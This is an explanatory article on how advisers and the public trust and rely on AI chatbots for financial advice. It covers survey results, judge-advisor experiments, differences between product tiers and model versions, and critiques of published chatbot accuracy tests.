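# Trust in AI financial advice: how advisers and clients judge chatbots, and what one product says about the technology

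## What does it mean to trust AI financial advice, and which AI is meant?

AI financial advice is guidance about saving, borrowing, investing, insurance or retirement that comes from an artificial-intelligence program instead of a person. Most people get it from a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Each of these runs on a large language model (or "model"), a program that its developer has trained on large amounts of text and that answers in ordinary language. By May 2026, more than 200 million people a month were asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and plans, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Whether that is wise depends partly on how good the answers are and partly on what people do with them, and both vary more than one might expect from the single word "AI".

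### Advisers, robo-advisers and chatbots

Clients pay a financial adviser to recommend what to do with their money. The adviser first asks about income, debts, family, tax and how large a loss the client could bear, then makes a recommendation. The two often stay in contact for years, during which the adviser sometimes has to talk the client out of selling in a slump. Many advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal or professional duty to act in the client's best interest even when another recommendation would pay the adviser more. Which advisers owe this duty, and when, depends on the country and the licence.

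The duty gives the client somebody to hold to account, but it does not guarantee good advice. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists high fees, behavioural biases, conflicts of interest and misconduct among the problems that earlier research found in human advisers.

ChatGPT owes its users no such duty. It is "not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser, broker-dealer, tax preparer, or law firm", according to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*, which leaves responsibility for every decision with the user. For some professionals, that is enough to rule it out. *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (Cohen, 2026) quotes the president of Osaic, an American wealth-management firm, as saying there is "no way" she would give her bank details to an "unregulated AI tool". Her objection concerns regulation and the custody of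 data, so it would apply even if every answer were flawless.

Robo-advisers are older than chatbots and work differently. A robo-adviser's client fills in a questionnaire about age, goals and tolerance for losses. Fixed rules turn the answers into a portfolio, usually of funds, which the service often buys and manages. Clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio. A chatbot takes any question in any wording, and may answer the same question differently at another time. The two terms do get mixed up. Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*, asked whether the models behind ChatGPT could serve as a "robo-advisor for the masses", meaning a cheap source of advice in general.

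An AI tool in the adviser's own office is a different case. OpenAI sells one called ChatGPT for Financial Services, which it developed with the bank Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore. Fortune (2026) reported that only "eligible institutions" with an enterprise account can get it. With such a tool, a professional asks the question, reads the answer and decides what to tell the client, who may never learn that a model was involved. The professional has the same duties as before and is paid to notice the model's mistakes.

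### Three questions and one bad answer

Suppose an adviser asks a free chatbot about a client's pension, gets a wrong answer about the tax treatment, and concludes that AI cannot give financial advice. That conclusion confuses three questions: whether this product is good enough for the job, whether today's best systems are, and whether later systems will be. A product is what the user interacts with, meaning a particular version of a model together with its instructions, access to data and tools, price tier and interface. The wrong answer is direct evidence about the product. How much evidence it provides about today's best systems depends on how close the product comes to them, and it provides even less about later systems.

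A 2023 study shows how much a judgment of AI's financial knowledge can depend on which model is tested. Niszczota and Abbas gave OpenAI's models a financial literacy test of 21 single-choice questions on topics such as compound interest, inflation and employers' pension contributions. They put each question to each model 20 times because the replies varied. Guessing would have scored 33%. The free version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, scored 65%, while the paid version, running on GPT-4, scored 99%. Someone testing the free version would have been right to call it unreliable on basic money questions, but wrong to say the same of the best system available that day. Someone who dismissed the whole approach when ChatGPT first appeared, in November 2022, would have been contradicted by GPT-4's results about four months later.

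Those scores are now out of date, and the test was easy. It drew on questions that researchers use to measure ordinary households' financial knowledge, and a person can define diversification correctly and still give terrible advice. But the same reasoning applies to harder tasks. A sound answer from any product proves that the technology can produce one, while an unsound answer proves only that this product produced it. People readily infer more from a failure, and researchers use the term algorithmic transference for the loss of confidence in other algorithms after one fails. People can just as easily infer too much from a success, but the paid version's near-perfect score didn't help anyone using the free one.

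### From the model to the answer on the screen

Suppose a woman with $40,000 in a savings account asks whether she should use it to pay down her mortgage. Leaving aside taxes, early-repayment charges and her need for ready cash, the answer depends on the interest rates on her mortgage and savings. If her savings earn 4%, paying down a mortgage at 6.5% is better, because it saves her a certain 6.5% a year. If the mortgage rate is 3%, she does better to leave the money where it is. To answer competently, an adviser or chatbot must therefore find out her mortgage rate.

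Which model answers her question depends on what she pays. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from October 2026 the free version and the low-priced Go plan used GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats. Most paid plans used GPT-6 Sol, and the top reasoning setting on the Pro plan used GPT-6 Astra. Three friends on different plans could ask "ChatGPT" the mortgage question in the same week and get answers from three different models. The technology news site The Decoder thinks many people don't realise this because they assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". In August, OpenAI objected to the site's description of an earlier version of this arrangement as a restriction on free users, because their version had improved. The Decoder agreed that it had, but maintained that the tiers differ and said the gap was hard to miss in its own testing.

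OpenAI's figures from that month suggest that how recent a model is can matter more than whether the user pays for it. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI evaluation on financial, medical and legal prompts. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with the free model of the day than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with the paid one. For every 100 answers in which the older model made factual errors, the free model would have made them in about 38 and the paid model in about 32. The evaluation measured only factual errors, and a financial plan may have all its facts right and still suit the client badly. A model's name does not fully identify it either, because the GPT-5.6 Sol in the chat window in August was a different version from the one in OpenAI's tools for longer work and programming.

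Another layer is the instructions that the company running a chatbot normally gives the model, which the user never sees. They cover tone, what to refuse and when to recommend a professional. Small changes to them can affect the answers in ways that are hard to predict from the wording. When Niszczota and Abbas put the sentence "You are a financial advisor" before their test questions, scores fell by six percentage points for one variant of GPT-3.5 and by two for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT dropped from 50% to 10% on the two inflation items but gained eight points on the items about tax-favoured assets. The scores of GPT-4, the stronger model, changed less, which gives some reason to expect smaller changes in its successors.

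The advice also depends on what data the model can access. OpenAI's launch announcement for linked accounts shows two ChatGPT answers to the same request, for a plan to save a little more over the coming months. Without access to the user's accounts, ChatGPT gave generic advice to cancel duplicate subscriptions, wait 48 hours before an impulse purchase and set aside $75 a week. With access, it worked from a $110,000 salary and a table of spending since February, capped each spending category and estimated the total saving at about $705 a month.

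With access to the user's data, the second answer is far more specific, but it is wrong by its own figures. The table lists about $1,620 spent on restaurants and drinks between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month. A cap of $450 would save about $50 a month, but the plan lists a saving of $200. The caps on shopping and transport have the same fault, and the whole plan would save about half the advertised amount at best. A user could catch the mistake with a calculator, but may feel less need to check after seeing her own spending in a neat table. The default model for such conversations was then GPT-5.5 Thinking, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the mistake reflects the product as it was in May 2026.

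Whether the woman with the mortgage could link her accounts would also have depended on the date. OpenAI opened linked accounts to Pro subscribers in the United States in May 2026, to the cheaper Plus plan in June and to free users in October. Linking may still not supply her mortgage rate. OpenAI warns that some banks share balances without loan details or interest rates. She can type the rate in herself, and ChatGPT can store it for later conversations. ChatGPT cannot access her accounts in a "temporary chat".

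The product also includes its tools and permissions. ChatGPT with linked accounts can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot move money, make trades or change pension contributions, so the woman must carry out any plan herself. A version with a stronger model or more data is not always more useful for a given question. In October ChatGPT became able to build small interactive calculators inside a conversation, which suit a question about two interest rates, but the Pro setting with the strongest model lacked this feature. OpenAI says the professional edition includes company accounts, earnings transcripts and data on private firms, which help a banker but not a household with a mortgage. A complaint that "ChatGPT got my mortgage question wrong" is therefore hard to assess without the date, the plan, the setting and the loan details the model had.

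### Trust is one thing and reliance another

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an adviser or a system is competent and well-meaning enough to depend on, while reliance is behaviour, letting advice change one's decision. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), summarising earlier research, describes the two as related but not interchangeable. A man may trust his adviser completely and never get round to raising his pension contributions as advised. A woman with serious doubts about chatbots may still follow one's plan for her credit-card debt because it is available at midnight and she cannot afford an adviser.

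How closely trust and reliance go together depends on how researchers measure them. Kapadia and colleagues had 285 American adults rate written advice on invented financial cases, and trust was the rating most strongly associated with intended reliance. But intended reliance meant saying they would feel comfortable following the advice, so both measures were opinions given on the same form. Niszczota and Abbas measured what people did. Their participants guessed how well GPT-3.5 had scored on the literacy test, and later received its advice on a savings problem. Those who expected a higher score did not follow the advice more closely; if anything, they followed it slightly less. An expected test score captures only the competence half of trust, and the analysis covered one task and 184 people, but the result is still a reason not to infer behaviour from an opinion survey.

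### How researchers measure the pull of advice

The standard method for observing reliance is the judge-advisor experiment, which Hanaki and colleagues trace to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The "judge" is the participant, who has to decide; the "advisor" is whatever supplies the advice, human or machine. The judge gives a first answer alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Because all three sit on the same scale, the researcher can calculate how far the advice pulled the judge:

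weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say a financial adviser is deciding how much of a client's portfolio to hold in shares. She first picks 60%, an AI recommends 40%, and she settles on 55%. She has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the AI's recommendation, so the weight she gave the advice is (55 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she moved halfway towards it, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

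The formula gives no weight when the advice matches the judge's first answer, because the denominator is zero, although the judge may have found the agreement very reassuring. When the advice is close to the first answer, small changes in the judge's answer can produce extreme weights. For example, a judge who goes from 60% to 55% after advice of 58% has a weight of 2.5. Researchers commonly trim such results to the nearest limit, here 1.

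In the savings problem that Niszczota and Abbas set, participants gave the model's advice an average weight of 0.65, more than they gave their own first answer. The researchers compare this with 0.39, the average in a recent meta-analysis of advice-taking studies. The difference is only suggestive, because the problem called for a calculation that many people find hard, and participants might have relied just as heavily on a human who offered to do it.

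When people choose between only two options, such as "convert the pension" and "leave it alone", researchers can't measure how far an answer moves toward the advice, so they count changes of mind. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) did this, and showed participants the advice only when it contradicted their first choice, after a trial run with ten students in which nobody changed an answer that the advice confirmed. Studies of advice-taking also usually give participants the advice for free. In a study of stock-price forecasts, Hanaki and colleagues made participants bid for it first, because real clients must decide what advice is worth before they hear it.

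### Why too much and too little need a right answer

Weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice, but not whether they should have. The adviser who went from 60% to 55% may have moved too little or too much, and nobody can tell which without a correct share for that client. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. To identify either, a researcher needs a correct answer that does not depend on the judge or the AI.

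Some money questions have a right answer. To build up $10,000 in three years at 4% interest, paid monthly, a saver must put away about $262 at the end of each month, whatever their temperament. Niszczota and Abbas chose a problem of this kind. Forecasts can be checked only later, and Hanaki and colleagues scored each one against the actual share price 30 days on. That test is objective, but it mixes skill with luck, and sound advice can lose money for a month or a year. Most of what advisers do can be judged only by other professionals. OpenAI worked with more than 50 professionals to evaluate its finance feature and reported scores of 79 out of 100 for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 82.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro on a benchmark that combines expert grades with accuracy. Expert grades reflect the graders' habits, so a model could lose marks for correct advice that departs from common practice.

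When decisions have right answers, a table can separate good reliance on AI from bad. In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option, the AI recommends the right option 80 times and the wrong one 20 times. A client follows 70 of the 80 good recommendations and 15 of the 20 bad ones.

| | Client follows | Client rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 70 | 10 (under-reliance) | 80 |
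| AI is wrong | 15 (over-reliance) | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The client makes 25 errors in 100 recommendations, 10 by rejecting good advice and 15 by accepting bad advice. She would have made only 20 by following every recommendation, even though her 85% acceptance rate looks like healthy confidence in a source that is right 80% of the time. Her judgement has some value, since 5 of her 15 rejections were of bad advice, compared with about 3 if she had chosen them at random. But she gains by overruling the AI only if she is right more than half the time when she does it, because a wrong rejection adds as many errors as a correct one removes.

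The acceptance rate alone is nearly useless for measuring how well a client tells good recommendations from bad. A client who accepts 85 recommendations makes 5 errors if she accepts all 80 good ones and 5 bad ones, but 35 if she accepts all 20 bad ones and only 65 of the good ones. The rate also exaggerates the AI's influence. If the client would have made the same choice as the AI in 60 cases anyway, the AI could have changed her choice only in the other 40, and it did so in 25 of them.

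The AI may still have helped her, even if she would have done better by always following its advice. If she would have got 60 cases right alone, she now gets 75. The table also counts all errors equally, though one irreversible pension transfer can outweigh a dozen poor choices of savings account.

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. Hanaki and colleagues trace the discussion of it to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, on people who underused algorithms after learning that they were imperfect, even though the algorithms did better than human forecasters.

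Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises experiments in which Logg, Minson and Moore found it among lay people who made estimates and forecasts. The effect weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

Some of the apparent contradiction may come from which human the algorithm is compared with. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which describing the human and the algorithm differently changed how competent each seemed, and so what people did. Neither aversion nor appreciation implies a mistake. A client shows aversion if she gives identical advice less weight when it comes from an algorithm than from an adviser, but if the algorithm is poor and the adviser good, she may still be following the algorithm too much. Relying on both equally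 can also be a mistake. In the first experiment by Hanaki and colleagues, participants relied on an algorithm's stock forecasts about as heavily as on those of professional analysts, and they overpaid most for the algorithm's forecasts, which were the least accurate on offer.

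## What do advisers and the public say about AI advice?

Experiments can measure reliance on AI advice directly, but most public claims about trust in it rest on opinion surveys. More than a dozen surveys asked advisers or the public about AI and money in 2025 and 2026. The results of the adviser surveys are fairly consistent. In surveys of the public, the share using AI for money matters ranges from about a seventh to four-fifths, and much of that spread comes from differences in who was surveyed and how the question was worded.

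### Advisers accept the notes and refuse the recommendations

Somewhere between half and three-quarters of American advisers use AI at work. In August 2025, Broadridge, which sells technology to financial firms, and the Financial Services Institute, a trade association, found that 51% of 428 advisers and staff used it (PLANADVISER, *Doubts About AI Persist Among Advisers, May Contribute to Slow Adoption*). Morningstar, an investment-research company, surveyed 527 US advisers at about the same time and found that 67% did (*How Financial Advisors Can Deliver Value in 2026*). T3 (2026), which runs a technology conference for advisers, found that 52% of 2,906 respondents used AI, up from 41% a year earlier, but it counted AI note-taking tools separately. J.D. Power, a consumer-research company, reported the highest figure, 73% in 2026, but that figure covers only advisers who are employees, and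 independent advisers are adopting AI more slowly (InvestmentNews, *AI use reshapes advisor satisfaction and deepens client trust, separate studies reveal*, 2026).

Advisers in Morningstar's survey used AI mainly for internal tasks such as meeting summaries (26%), brainstorming (25%) and client communications (25%). *Impact of AI on Financial Planning* (2025) shows a similar pattern in other countries. It reports a survey of 6,206 planners in 24 territories, carried out in November and December 2024 by the Financial Planning Standards Board (FPSB), which oversees the Certified Financial Planner qualification outside the United States. Among planners using AI, 41% used it to communicate with clients, 16% to create or analyse financial plans and 11% to manage portfolios. In its summary, FPSB says 64% of planners report that their firm "is using AI", but that figure combines 38% whose firms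 had AI in use, 16% whose firms were only testing it and 10% whose firms planned to start within a year.

Advisor360, which sells software to advisory firms, asked US advisers which tasks AI should complete without an adviser's review. A research company emailed the survey in September and October 2025, and about 300 advisers replied. Between 24% and 34% would let AI do each of several routine jobs unreviewed, such as scheduling meetings or updating client records, according to Advisor360's *2026 Connected Wealth Report* (2026). Only 8% would let it rebalance portfolios or execute trades unreviewed, and a quarter wanted to check everything. Only 3% said they trust AI-generated financial recommendations, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisors warm to AI, but still have trust issues* (2026).

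In the same survey, 93% agreed that they want to "remain in control of final decisions and advice when using AI tools" (72% strongly and 21% somewhat). This is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because advisers are responsible for whatever they recommend, whoever drafted it. They would probably also want the final say on a junior colleague's draft, though Advisor360 didn't ask about that.

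The two companies also got different answers on whether generative AI is a help or a threat. In Advisor360's survey, 74% called it a help to their practice, 8% a threat and 18% neither. In Morningstar's, a couple of months earlier, 46% were unsure which it would be and 21% saw a threat. An adviser who likes her note-taking tool but worries about the next ten years could answer "help" to a question about today and "unsure" to one about the future. The samples may differ too, since Advisor360's respondents came mostly from large firms, with a median of $65 billion under management. The share calling AI a help in Advisor360's survey also changes from year to year. It was 64% in 2024 and 85% in 2025. Among the advisers in Morningstar's survey who saw a threat, the most common worry was that clients might see AI as a replacement for advice.

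Few of these advisers seem to believe AI can never do the core of their job. In the FPSB survey, 60% agreed AI will improve the quality of financial planning advice, although 42% named accuracy and reliability among their main concerns. In a later Morningstar study, *Advisors Are Using AI Everywhere. Is It Actually Creating Value?*, advisers judged 13 uses of generative AI in financial planning. Note-taking was the only one they consistently rated as most valuable, and most saw little added value in goal-setting, holistic advice or coaching clients. That may be a fair judgement of the tools they have, but an adviser who has only used AI to take notes has little basis for judging how well it would do the other tasks.

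Advisers also encounter AI through their clients. Wealthtime, a British investment platform for advisers, surveyed 175 of them and published the results in August 2026. *Advisers say clients are using AI tools to support advice* (Jones, 2026) reports that 63% knew of clients using AI in relation to their advice, and that advisers estimated, on average, that 28% of their clients did so. The most common uses were preparing questions for meetings (59%) and checking advice already given (50%), while 35% of advisers said some clients generated their own recommendations. Only 2% had lost a client as a result. This is only partly reassuring, because the figure excludes people who asked a chatbot instead of contacting an adviser, and clients who leave don't always say why.

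### How many people ask AI about money?

Two surveys of British adults in April 2026 produced very different estimates of how many use AI for personal finance. *AI Consumer Research* (2026), which the research firm Yonder carried out for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, put the figure at 16%. STRAT7's *How AI is changing financial customer behaviour* (2026) put it at 55%. Lloyds, a bank, had found 56% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI*.

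American figures divide in the same way. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reported 18% from a Gallup poll for Edward Jones, a financial-services firm. The CFP Board, which certifies American financial planners, found 17% among 1,044 people in *Steering Clear of Financial Misinformation* (2025). The figures were higher in J.D. Power's *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025), at 51%, and in TD Bank's *2026 AI Insights Report* (2026), at 55% of 2,504 adults. The highest figure of all comes from the FCA's July 2026 survey of 666 people, *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*.

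| Survey | Whom it counted | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, April 2026 | UK adults with an everyday bank account | Currently using an AI tool for at least one listed money task | 16% |
| CFP Board, April 2025 | Americans aged 25–64 with household incomes over $50,000 | Using generative AI to answer financial questions | 17% |
| Kemp, March–April 2026 | US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year | Seeking it from AI tools | 18% |
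| J.D. Power, July 2025 | US consumers, apparently only those who use AI | Using AI for "financial advice or information" in the past three months | 51% |
| TD Bank, February 2026 | US adults | Using AI "to help manage their finances" | 55% |
| STRAT7, April 2026 | UK adults | Using AI platforms for financial questions | 55% |
| FCA, July 2026 | UK residents aged 18–40 who own or are considering investments | Having used AI for help with investing | About 80% |

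Part of the gap comes from the denominators. Gallup's 18% leaves out the quarter of American adults who sought no guidance from anyone. The share of all adults is 13% or 14%, so the headline of Morga (2026), *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, overstates the poll's result. J.D. Power describes its 51% as a share of consumers, but it must be a share mainly or only of AI users. In its survey, 49% said they don't use AI tools to find information or answer questions, yet only 27% said in a later question that they "never" use AI for banking and financial services. The share of all consumers who had used AI for financial advice or information would then be about 26%.

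The wording of the questions explains more of the difference. For the FCA, Yonder asked whether people were currently using AI to help with jobs such as budgeting, reviewing a pension or filing a tax return, or to do those jobs for them. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how student loans work would probably answer no, but STRAT7's "financial questions" would include her. The FCA survey also found that 67% of people use AI for some purpose, so STRAT7's 55% would mean that about four in five AI users have asked it something about money. It is believable that so many have asked at least one such question at some time, but much less believable that they regularly use AI for help with a pension.

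The same applies to "advice" and "information". A person may ask a chatbot what an index fund is and whether to put $20,000 into one, and only the second question seeks advice. Gallup asked about "guidance", while J.D. Power's "advice or information" covers both. TD Bank's phrase, AI that helps manage someone's finances, is broader still and could include a spending tracker in a banking app. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* described the 55% as people who had asked large language models for financial advice. TD reported only 10% for the year before. Trust in AI among its respondents rose much less over the same period, from about half to 62%, so a change in the question may partly explain the fivefold increase in use.

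Young investors are an unusual group, but age doesn't explain everything. Fidelity International, an investment company, found that 36% of British retail investors aged 18 to 34 use AI to inform investment decisions, according to Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026). That is less than half the FCA's figure for a similar age group. The FCA counted anyone who had used AI for help with investing, even once, and included people who did not yet own investments.

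The way each survey recruited people could also matter. Gallup drew its 5,075 respondents from a panel designed to represent the US population, while TD used volunteers from an online panel, who may be keener on technology than average. But Yonder also used an online panel and got 16%, so this can't be the main reason. People may also describe the same behaviour differently. Among Gallup's guidance-seekers, 73% had done their own internet research. Someone who reads an AI-written summary above Google's search results might report that as research, as AI use or as both.

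The high and low figures can therefore both be right. About one American adult in seven sought financial guidance from AI in the year to spring 2026, and perhaps half of adults in Britain have asked a chatbot a question about money. In EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries, 49% had used AI in the previous six months to support savings and investment decisions. "Support" is a loose word, so the figure gives little indication of how many people let AI decide.

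### What the public asks for

Ordinary users are less cautious than advisers about asking AI for recommendations. Among people in the FCA's April survey who used AI for money tasks, 72% had it summarise, explain or simplify information, and 61% had it suggest what they should do. They used it most for difficult subjects. About a third of those shopping for pensions or investments used AI, as did nearly half of the small group seeking debt advice. STRAT7 found that 40% of people who use AI for financial questions had asked for investment guidance, and those people had invested an average of £2,350 based on an answer.

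Few people say they simply follow AI's financial advice. When Yonder asked what people did after consulting AI about a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, said they had compared the answer with other sources, while between 14% and 25% said they had followed the AI's suggestion. By contrast, JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026) reports that 73% of Canadians who use AI for financial advice act on it, though "acting on" advice might include checking it and then doing something similar. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people like to say they checked the advice they received.

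People are less willing to use AI as it takes over more of the decision. Of Yonder's respondents, 36% would use a hypothetical service that only makes recommendations, 30% one that acts with permission each time, and 20% one that acts alone within limits the customer has set. TD's respondents were similarly reluctant. For financial planning advice, 13% preferred an AI tool alone, 47% a human with AI support, and 39% a human only. For setting a budget, 24% were happy with the tool alone. Like advisers, the public would limit what AI does, but it is more willing than they are to let AI act.

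### Stated trust and reported use

Americans trust financial advisers far more than AI. In the Gallup poll, 79% of American adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, and about a quarter had a great deal. For AI, about three in ten had at least some confidence, and 3% had a great deal. Morga describes a disconnect between the sources people trust and the ones they use, which might suggest, but doesn't establish, that people use AI despite distrusting it.

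For both advisers and AI, more people trust the source than use it. While 79% of adults express confidence in advisers, about 24% used one, since three-quarters sought guidance and 32% of those used an adviser. Roughly 30% have confidence in AI, and 13% or 14% used it. The gap is larger for advisers, who cost money. Among guidance-seekers whom Gallup classed as financially stressed, 14% had used an adviser and 21% had used AI. Among the "financially fulfilled", 60% had used an adviser and 15% had used AI. Many people who ask a chatbot may be choosing between it and a relative, because a professional was never a realistic option.

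People who have used AI for their finances trust it more than those who haven't. In the FCA's April survey, 57% of these users thought tools like ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, compared with 26% of all respondents. Users may trust AI more because it gave them good answers, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it, and a single survey can't establish which. Some of their confidence is misplaced, since 41% wrongly believed they would have a formal route of complaint if a general-purpose chatbot's investment advice went wrong.

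People also trust AI to do some things much more than others, so a single survey figure can suggest either that most people trust AI or that most don't. In the FCA survey, 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly and 53% to give useful guidance, but only 20% trusted them to admit when they don't know something and 16% to avoid giving misleading information. In TD's survey, 62% trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, but only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations independently.

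The CFP Board came closest to asking about reliance when it asked how comfortable people would be acting on information from each source without verifying it further. For generative AI, 38% were comfortable, compared with 74% for a financial adviser. Only 17% reported using generative AI for financial questions. Assuming the same people answered both questions, more than half of those comfortable acting on AI's information weren't using it, so their answers were guesses about how they would behave. Enthusiasm was lower in an April 2026 survey of 1,000 adults by Addition Wealth, a financial-guidance platform. PLANADVISER's *While Clients May Be Using AI, They Still Want Human Support* reports that 14% fully trusted AI to assist their financial decisions and 5% preferred guidance entirely from AI.

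### Who paid for the surveys

Most sponsors sell something the results could help promote. Advisor360, Morningstar and Broadridge sell software to advisers, and the first two advertise their own AI assistants alongside their findings. Edward Jones, by contrast, sells human advice, and the CFP Board certifies the people who give it. American Banker reported that TD plans to market itself as "simply human". STRAT7 sells research to financial brands that want to reach AI users. The FCA is a regulator and has no product to sell.

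The sponsors' interests don't explain the gap in the usage figures. TD gains from customers' attachment to human bankers, yet it reported one of the highest shares using AI. The FCA's 16% is close to the figures from the two sponsors with most reason to prefer a low one. The sponsors' interests are clearer in their conclusions. Advisor360 found that advisers don't trust AI's output and advises firms to choose technology partners with strong compliance. Wealthtime's managing director concluded that there is "no substitute for professional advice", although its survey of advisers did not compare the quality of professional and AI advice.

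### Which AI did they have in mind?

A few of the surveys asked about brands. In T3's survey, 41% of advisers used ChatGPT, 21% used Microsoft Copilot and 14% used Google Gemini. Finextra's *28m Brits use AI tools to help manage their money* reports that six in ten of the Britons in the Lloyds survey who used AI for their finances had used ChatGPT. STRAT7 found that satisfaction with ChatGPT was 76%, against 72% for paid financial advisers, but trust in it was only 53%, against 92% for bank websites.

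The other surveys mostly grouped products together. The FCA's trust question covered "AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini", and FPSB offered planners a single answer for all large language models. FPSB's list of AI types also included robo-advice tools, so a planner whose firm used only a questionnaire and fixed rules could have reported using AI. None of the published results separate free users from paying ones, identify the model version or show when respondents last used it.

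In Advisor360's survey, 46% of advisers named lack of trust in AI's outputs as a reason not to use AI tools, but they may have been judging different products. One may have caught a mistake by her firm's approved assistant the previous week, another may have tried a free chatbot once in 2023, and a third may have tried nothing and read about a failure in the trade press. The first has evidence about a product she could use today, the second about one that no longer exists, and the third about whatever the journalist tested. A survey could separate these cases by asking which product people had used, on which plan and how recently. Without those questions, the 46% figure shows how common distrust is among advisers, but not whether the tools they could now use deserve it.

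## How do advisers test chatbots, and what can such tests show?

Most published tests of chatbots work the same way. Someone writes a set of questions and puts them to a chatbot, experts grade the answers, and the trade press reports a percentage. That percentage depends not only on the chatbot but also on who wrote the questions, what the graders counted as a fault, and whether the chatbot could ask questions of its own.

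### A hundred questions to ChatGPT

In November 2024 Investing in the Web, a site that reviews brokers, put 100 questions to ChatGPT Search, which searches the web before it answers. Vitali reported in *ChatGPT Search Fails in 35% of Finance-Related Queries* that 65 answers were correct, 29 were incomplete or misleading, and 6 were wrong. Most of the questions were one line long, such as "How can I lower my bank fees?", and included no details about the person asking.

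Vitali published a comment on every answer, which few testers do, so anyone can check what counted as a fault. Four of the six wrong answers gave outdated or inaccurate figures, two about Swedish pensions (the tester was in Sweden) and two about brokers' interest rates. A saver could lose money by relying on them. The other two answers are less clearly wrong. ChatGPT's answer on when to buy and sell investments failed mainly because it left out statistics on how badly most people time the market. Its comparison of robo-advisers with ordinary platforms was "generally accurate", but in Vitali's opinion not neutral about fees.

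The 29 answers in the middle category fell short for different reasons. Seven lost marks for assuming that the user was American or for looking only at American markets. An answer about the main measures of an economy was incomplete because it omitted investment, trade and the money supply, although Vitali did not dispute the measures it did list. The headline figure of 35% therefore combines errors, such as a wrong pension figure, with omissions, such as an incomplete list. Press reports repeated the three-way split but also blurred it. The Intermediary's *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to 35% of finance questions, research finds* called all 35 incorrect, and Davis (2025), in *'Well-Recognized Issues'*, wrote that ChatGPT had hallucinated, or made up, one answer in three, which nothing in the published comments supports.

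Even with perfect grading, a sample of 100 questions gives only a rough estimate of how often the chatbot's answers are faulty. If the site had drawn its questions at random from all the money questions people ask, the standard error for 35 faulty answers would be √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. The 95% range extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from 26% to 45% by an exact calculation. For the six wrong answers alone, the range is about 2% to 13%. The site would have needed about 400 questions to halve the width of these ranges.

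The site did not draw its questions at random, and the true uncertainty is larger. One question appears twice in the list. The answers on futures, forex and options trading all lost marks for the same reason, a lack of examples and statistics, so they are roughly one observation counted three times.

Small sets of questions also produce unstable rankings. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools with 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights, and Perplexity came top with 71%. In a 2026 Which? test of five tools with 15 questions, all about money, Perplexity tied with ChatGPT for last place on 60%. Both the tools and the questions had changed between the tests, and the scores don't show how much each change mattered.

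### Forty-six questions about wills and trusts

In August 2025, EncorEstate Plans, which sells estate-planning software to advisers, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Google AI Mode. The test used 46 questions, according to the company's own account, *Are ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, and Google AI Mode Accurate and Effective*. The company's support team of estate planners and paralegals graded the answers from A to F. The Daily Upside's *AI Bots Passed the CFA Level III Exam* mistakenly gives 46 as the number of large language models tested.

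Claude did best, with 39% As and 30% Bs, according to PLANADVISER's *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams*. Perplexity was three questions behind, with 37% As and 26% Bs. ChatGPT got a D or an F on 48% of questions, and Google AI Mode on 61%. Both figures include unanswered questions, which were graded F. Google AI Mode answered only 19 questions, and ChatGPT skipped 17.

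The published grades combine two different faults, failing to finish and giving bad advice. The percentages must cover all 46 questions, because 28 out of 46 is 61% and no whole number out of 19 is. If 27 of Google AI Mode's 28 bad grades (D or F) were for questions it never answered, at most one of its 19 answers earned a bad grade. ChatGPT had about 22 bad grades, and if 17 were for unanswered questions, about five of its 29 answers earned one. The questions they answered may have been the easier ones.

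The prompt is probably why so many answers were missing. EncorEstate seems to have pasted in a long list of questions, because PLANADVISER's article mentions that ChatGPT and Claude sorted them into themes, which a chatbot can do only if it receives many at once. That would also explain why an answer printed in FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren't Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025) was so short. ChatGPT wrote two sentences about children who are bad with money and got a C. EncorEstate says it wanted to replicate how clients would use AI, but a worried parent would ask that question by itself.

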